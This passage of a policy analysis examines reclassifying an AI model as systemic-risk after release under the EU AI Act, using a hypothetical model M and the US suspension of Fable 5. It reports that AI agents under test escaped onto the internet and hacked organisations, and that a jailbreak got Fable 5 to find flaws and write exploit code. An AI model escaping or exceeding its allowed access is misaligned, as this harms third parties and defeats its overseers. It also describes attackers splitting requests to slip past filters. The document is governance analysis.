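Lawmakers could avoid most disputes about knowledge by starting the duties when a regulator tells the developer about the gain, as the Commission does when it designates a model by decision. But under the Commission's guidelines, if a provider should have notified the Commission and did not, the provider's duties date back to when the model met the condition, and it may also face a fine.

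Notice gives everyone a definite date. If the Commission informed M's developer of a designation on day 120, nobody would have to argue about when a search should have found the framework or who had read the customer's email. The developer would also have some warning. When a provider contests its classification, the Commission sends the provider a draft of any rejection and hears its response before deciding, as the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires. A provider should have the same right to be heard on a draft designation.

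A regulator can also learn things that a developer cannot. Under the EU's relative definition, M's 58% has to be compared with the leading model's score in the same framework. M's developer could buy access to the leading model, but that model's safeguards would probably block the hacking tasks. The AI Office can demand information from both companies and run the framework on both models under the same conditions. It could also test a dozen models in one project, which would be cheaper than a dozen developers each discovering the same framework.

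A rule that relies on notice alone has no effect until the regulator finds out. It also gives M's developer a reason to keep quiet, since its duties begin only when someone else raises the matter. Between day 0 and day 120, no one would have to do anything about the 58% score. A regulator with a small staff might take much longer than 120 days, and might never learn of the private fine-tune.

A duty to report information would help without changing anyone's regulatory status. The developer of a model close to the threshold would have a few weeks to tell the regulator about any credible result above it. The full duties would apply only if the regulator then gave notice. M's developer would have to send a short message after day 45, even if it doubted the score, and the regulator could do the expensive checking.

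When the work is private, only whoever did it can report the result. The firm that fine-tuned M is the only party that knows about the 54%, so requiring the original developer to report it would achieve nothing. The firm would need its own duty to report a large gain on a dangerous task, and it would first have to run a test that showed the gain.

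## What a change of status can achieve after release

Suppose the European Commission designates M as a systemic-risk model 120 days after the outside group published its 58% score. By then, M has been on the market for about ten months, and its developer cannot trace the downloaded copies. The designation will make people safer only if the developer can still carry out the duties that come with it.

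### Meeting the upper-tier duties late

Article 55 of the AI Act sets out the upper-tier duties, starting with evaluation. M's developer can evaluate M late, and perhaps better than it could have at release. The evaluation must use protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", according to RGPD's online copy of *Article 55*. By day 120 those arguably include the outside framework, which did not exist when M came out. But M's developer can no longer respond to a bad result by withholding the model, as it could have before release.

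The duty to assess and mitigate covers risks from a model's development, its placing on the market and its use. M's developer can still study all three, but it can change only future use of M, and only where it has some control over that use. If the problem is in the training data, fixing it requires a new version of the model, and the old copies remain unchanged.

| Duty | Model available only through its developer's servers | Model whose weights anyone can download |
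|---|---|---|
| Evaluate, including by attacking the model | Possible | Possible for the original weights, but not for private fine-tunes |
| Assess risks | Possible, with evidence from customers' requests | Possible, with much less evidence about use |
| Mitigate risks | Possible: filter requests, limit access or withdraw the model | Mostly impossible for existing copies |
| Track and report serious incidents | Possible | Only for incidents that others report or publicise |
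| Secure the model | Possible, unless someone has already stolen the weights | Pointless for weights that are already public |

The developer of a hosted model can therefore do most of what Article 55 requires, even months after release. It can test the model in the new framework, train a filter to recognise attacks, verify customers' identities, or switch the model off. These measures are imperfect because a scaffold can split an attack into small requests that each look harmless. To detect such attacks, the host would have to look for patterns across many requests, which means keeping customers' data for longer.

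For an open-weight model, duties that begin after release mainly produce information. M's developer could warn software companies about the kinds of flaws M can now find, and tell firms that build on M what the framework can do. It could also take down its own download page, though other sites may have copies. Designation would have more effect on later versions. Since the Commission treats a provider's own updates as part of the same model, the upper-tier duties would cover the next version of M before its developer published it.

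M is available both as a hosted service and as a download, so if the developer filters or withdraws the hosted version, an attacker can move to a downloaded copy, which has no filter and sends the developer no requests. Ordinary customers would lose the convenient version, and the developer would lose its only direct view of misuse. The restriction might still stop careless or unskilled attackers, who may not have the hardware or knowledge to run M themselves.

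### Open-source developers and older models

Designation would also end any open-source exemption that M had. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, M's developer already had to provide a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, and would now also have to document M for regulators and for firms that build on it. The developer can do this late if it kept good records, but a small laboratory whose staff have moved on might struggle. The documentation for other firms is probably more useful, since it must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and by day 120 that should include the 58% figure.

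The release date matters too, because providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to RGPD's *Article 111*. If M had come out in June 2025, its developer could argue that it did not have to act on a December 2026 designation for another eight months. The delay is reasonable for documentation, which takes time to reconstruct. It is harder to defend for tests of a dangerous ability that an outsider has just demonstrated, because an old model in a new framework is as useful to an attacker as a new model with the same score.

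### The Commission's powers

The European Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can also request mitigation if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider.

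The clause on restriction and withdrawal applies to "providers" and does not mention the systemic-risk class. Read literally, it would let the Commission ask M's developer to withdraw M without designating M as a systemic-risk model. The developer would no doubt reply that a company outside the class has no duty to control systemic risk, and that withdrawal without a breach is disproportionate. If the literal reading prevailed, the Commission could deal with an urgent danger directly and use designation for models that need longer supervision.

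The Commission's most prominent inquiry so far concerns companies already at the frontier. In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped onto the internet and hacked other organisations, including Hugging Face. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. As of 6 December, the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies, according to a spokesperson. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, since the Act exempts research and both escapes happened during tests.

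The inquiry gives little guidance on M, because nobody disputes that these companies develop leading models and no outsider's addition was at issue. It does give some idea of the pace. The escapes came to light in the summer, questions about them followed in October, and the Commission had still not opened a formal case in early December. A dispute over M's status could easily take longer, because it would raise harder questions, such as which scaffold to use in the comparison with the leading model.

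### The US withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest recent case of a government changing the position of released models happened in the United States and took hours. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

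Outside findings did play a part. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order came after the government learned of a report by researchers at Amazon. They had used a jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards, to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. This account of the cause comes from Anthropic, whose *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, said that the government's letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

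The Amazon researchers got past an Anthropic safeguard on an ability the model already had. They did not add anything to the model, as a scaffold or fine-tune does. This makes the case an imperfect precedent for M, whose framework raised a score without defeating a safeguard. Anthropic's response is more directly useful because the company ran a version of the check that would help with M. It gave the same tasks to other models and found that weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If these results are right, the report was poor evidence that Fable 5 posed a special danger. But they come from the company with the most to gain from them, and the government has not published its own analysis.

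Over the following two weeks Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On June 26 the department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), Anthropic had promised to report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and the department reserved the right to restore the licence requirement.

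A government can therefore change a hosted model's legal position overnight, and the developer can add a new safeguard within weeks. None of this would have worked on downloaded weights. However, Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help with such weights if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

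The legal basis for the June order was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used a confidential letter, a tool for telling one company that it needs a licence. The department relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the order to all foreign nationals. Export law covers the release of technology, and someone who sends Fable 5 a question never sees its weights or code. The essay is not convinced by the possible defence that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its replies, because the department has said before that potential access is not a release. A company challenged the order in court on June 23, a week before the department lifted it.

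Critics also objected to the lack of a standard. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system", with no formal testing and no agreed threshold for danger. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted in October that the federal framework was still unpublished, so a developer in M's position could not tell what kind of outside result would prompt the next order.

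### What late reclassification costs

The June order cut off a model that Anthropic said was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, because of a technique that Anthropic considered minor. Some of those users were defenders looking for flaws in their own software. An abrupt restriction affects them immediately, whereas a determined attacker may have another model ready.

A change of status can also push users towards models that nobody can restrict. An essay in Lawfare argues that the episode damaged trust among users worldwide. It mentions a Japanese laboratory that advertised its new model as free from the risk of export controls, and a post by the American defence contractor Palantir urging customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate". Both companies had something to sell, so their statements are weak evidence of how many customers moved. Still, if a government often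 withdraws hosted models on short notice, businesses have a good reason to download open-weight models instead.

Designation burdens small developers mainly because it brings such broad duties. The framework made M better at hacking, but the upper-tier duties cover every systemic risk. M's developer would have to assess whether M helps with biological weapons, for example, although no one has suggested that the framework changes this. A company with a thousand staff can add M to work it already does for other models, but one with twenty would have to hire specialists or pay outside testers for a model that may earn it little. Its cheapest lawful option might be to leave the EU market, though people who had already downloaded M would still have it.

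Developers could also try to protect their status by forbidding outside tools. A host could block any agent framework it had not approved, but this would shut out many harmless products and the independent researchers most likely to find a hidden ability. The developer of an open-weight model could add a licence term against scaffolds or fine-tuning, but criminals would ignore it. In the EU, the open-source exemption requires a licence that allows people to use, modify and distribute the model, so a developer that banned modification to avoid losing the exemption through designation would probably lose it anyway.

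Reclassification also takes time. If the Commission designated M on day 120, and serious tests took at least the 20 business days that the Code treats as appropriate, the developer would have results around day 148 at the earliest. It would then need to build and check a filter. A hosted model can be surpassed in less time than that. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in late June 2026 and had released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, by September. A late filter still has some value because companies often keep selling older models. Open-weight copies last longer, since nobody can retire them, but the developer cannot add a filter to them. Slow reclassification therefore helps most with hosted models that businesses have built into their products and will use for years, and least with downloaded models and with hosted models that customers soon abandon.

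### Narrower responses

Lawmakers could require a new test without changing M's status. After a credible outside result, the developer would run the hacking test in the new framework, send the regulator the score, and say what it intended to do about the hosted version. It would not have to examine M's knowledge of biology or write full documentation. At the $2,000 per run assumed earlier, twenty runs would cost $40,000, plus staff time. For an open-weight model, this would produce most of the information that designation does, much more cheaply. But a developer might report a worrying score and then do nothing, so a regulator would still need the power to demand a filter or a restriction. Article 93 may already give EU regulators that power.

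Anthropic's post describes a scale for judging jailbreaks that the company is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria: how far a technique takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others can find it. Regulators could apply the same criteria to scaffolds to decide which outside results deserve a response. M's framework would rate high for ease of discovery, because anyone can download it, and low for breadth, because it mainly helps with one kind of task. Its rating for capability gain would depend on whether attackers could already get 58% from another model without safeguards.

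A grace period would make it easier for developers to comply after designation. The European Commission had no enforcement powers during the first year of the duties, and the EU could likewise set later deadlines for a model that enters the class after release. M's developer might have to report serious incidents immediately, test M for hacking within two months, and finish the other assessments and the documentation within a year. A single long deadline would be simpler, but it would let the developer leave M's hacking ability untested until the documentation was due.

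Some critics of the June order want a clearer emergency power rather than none. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* proposes that Congress let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent statutory process. Such a power would suit a hosted M, since officials could restrict it while they checked the 58% result and restore it if the result proved wrong. For open-weight models, officials would have to use the power before publication. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that mandatory reviews must be backed by a ban on models that fail them, and notes the usual objection that a ban would stop only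 law-abiding users once the weights were out.

Staged release avoids more of these problems than any late measure can, because it delays publishing the weights, which the developer cannot undo. The developer first gives a model to a few users, then offers it to everyone through its own servers, and publishes the weights last, if at all. OpenAI began GPT-5.6 with a small group of partners at the government's request in June, and officials had approved a broad launch by early July. But a few weeks with chosen partners would not have revealed M's 58% result, since the framework appeared six months after release. M's developer would have had to withhold the weights for more than six months, and researchers who need to study or adapt them would have had to wait.

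The developer could shorten the wait by adding a margin to a model's score to allow for later additions. With a margin of 15 points, which would cover most of the measured gains from scaffolds, M would have counted as 46%, below the 50% line, and the developer would still have released its weights. A margin of 28 points, about the largest of those gains, would have prevented the release. It would also have prevented the release of every other model that scored more than 22%, including many that outsiders would never have raised to 50%.
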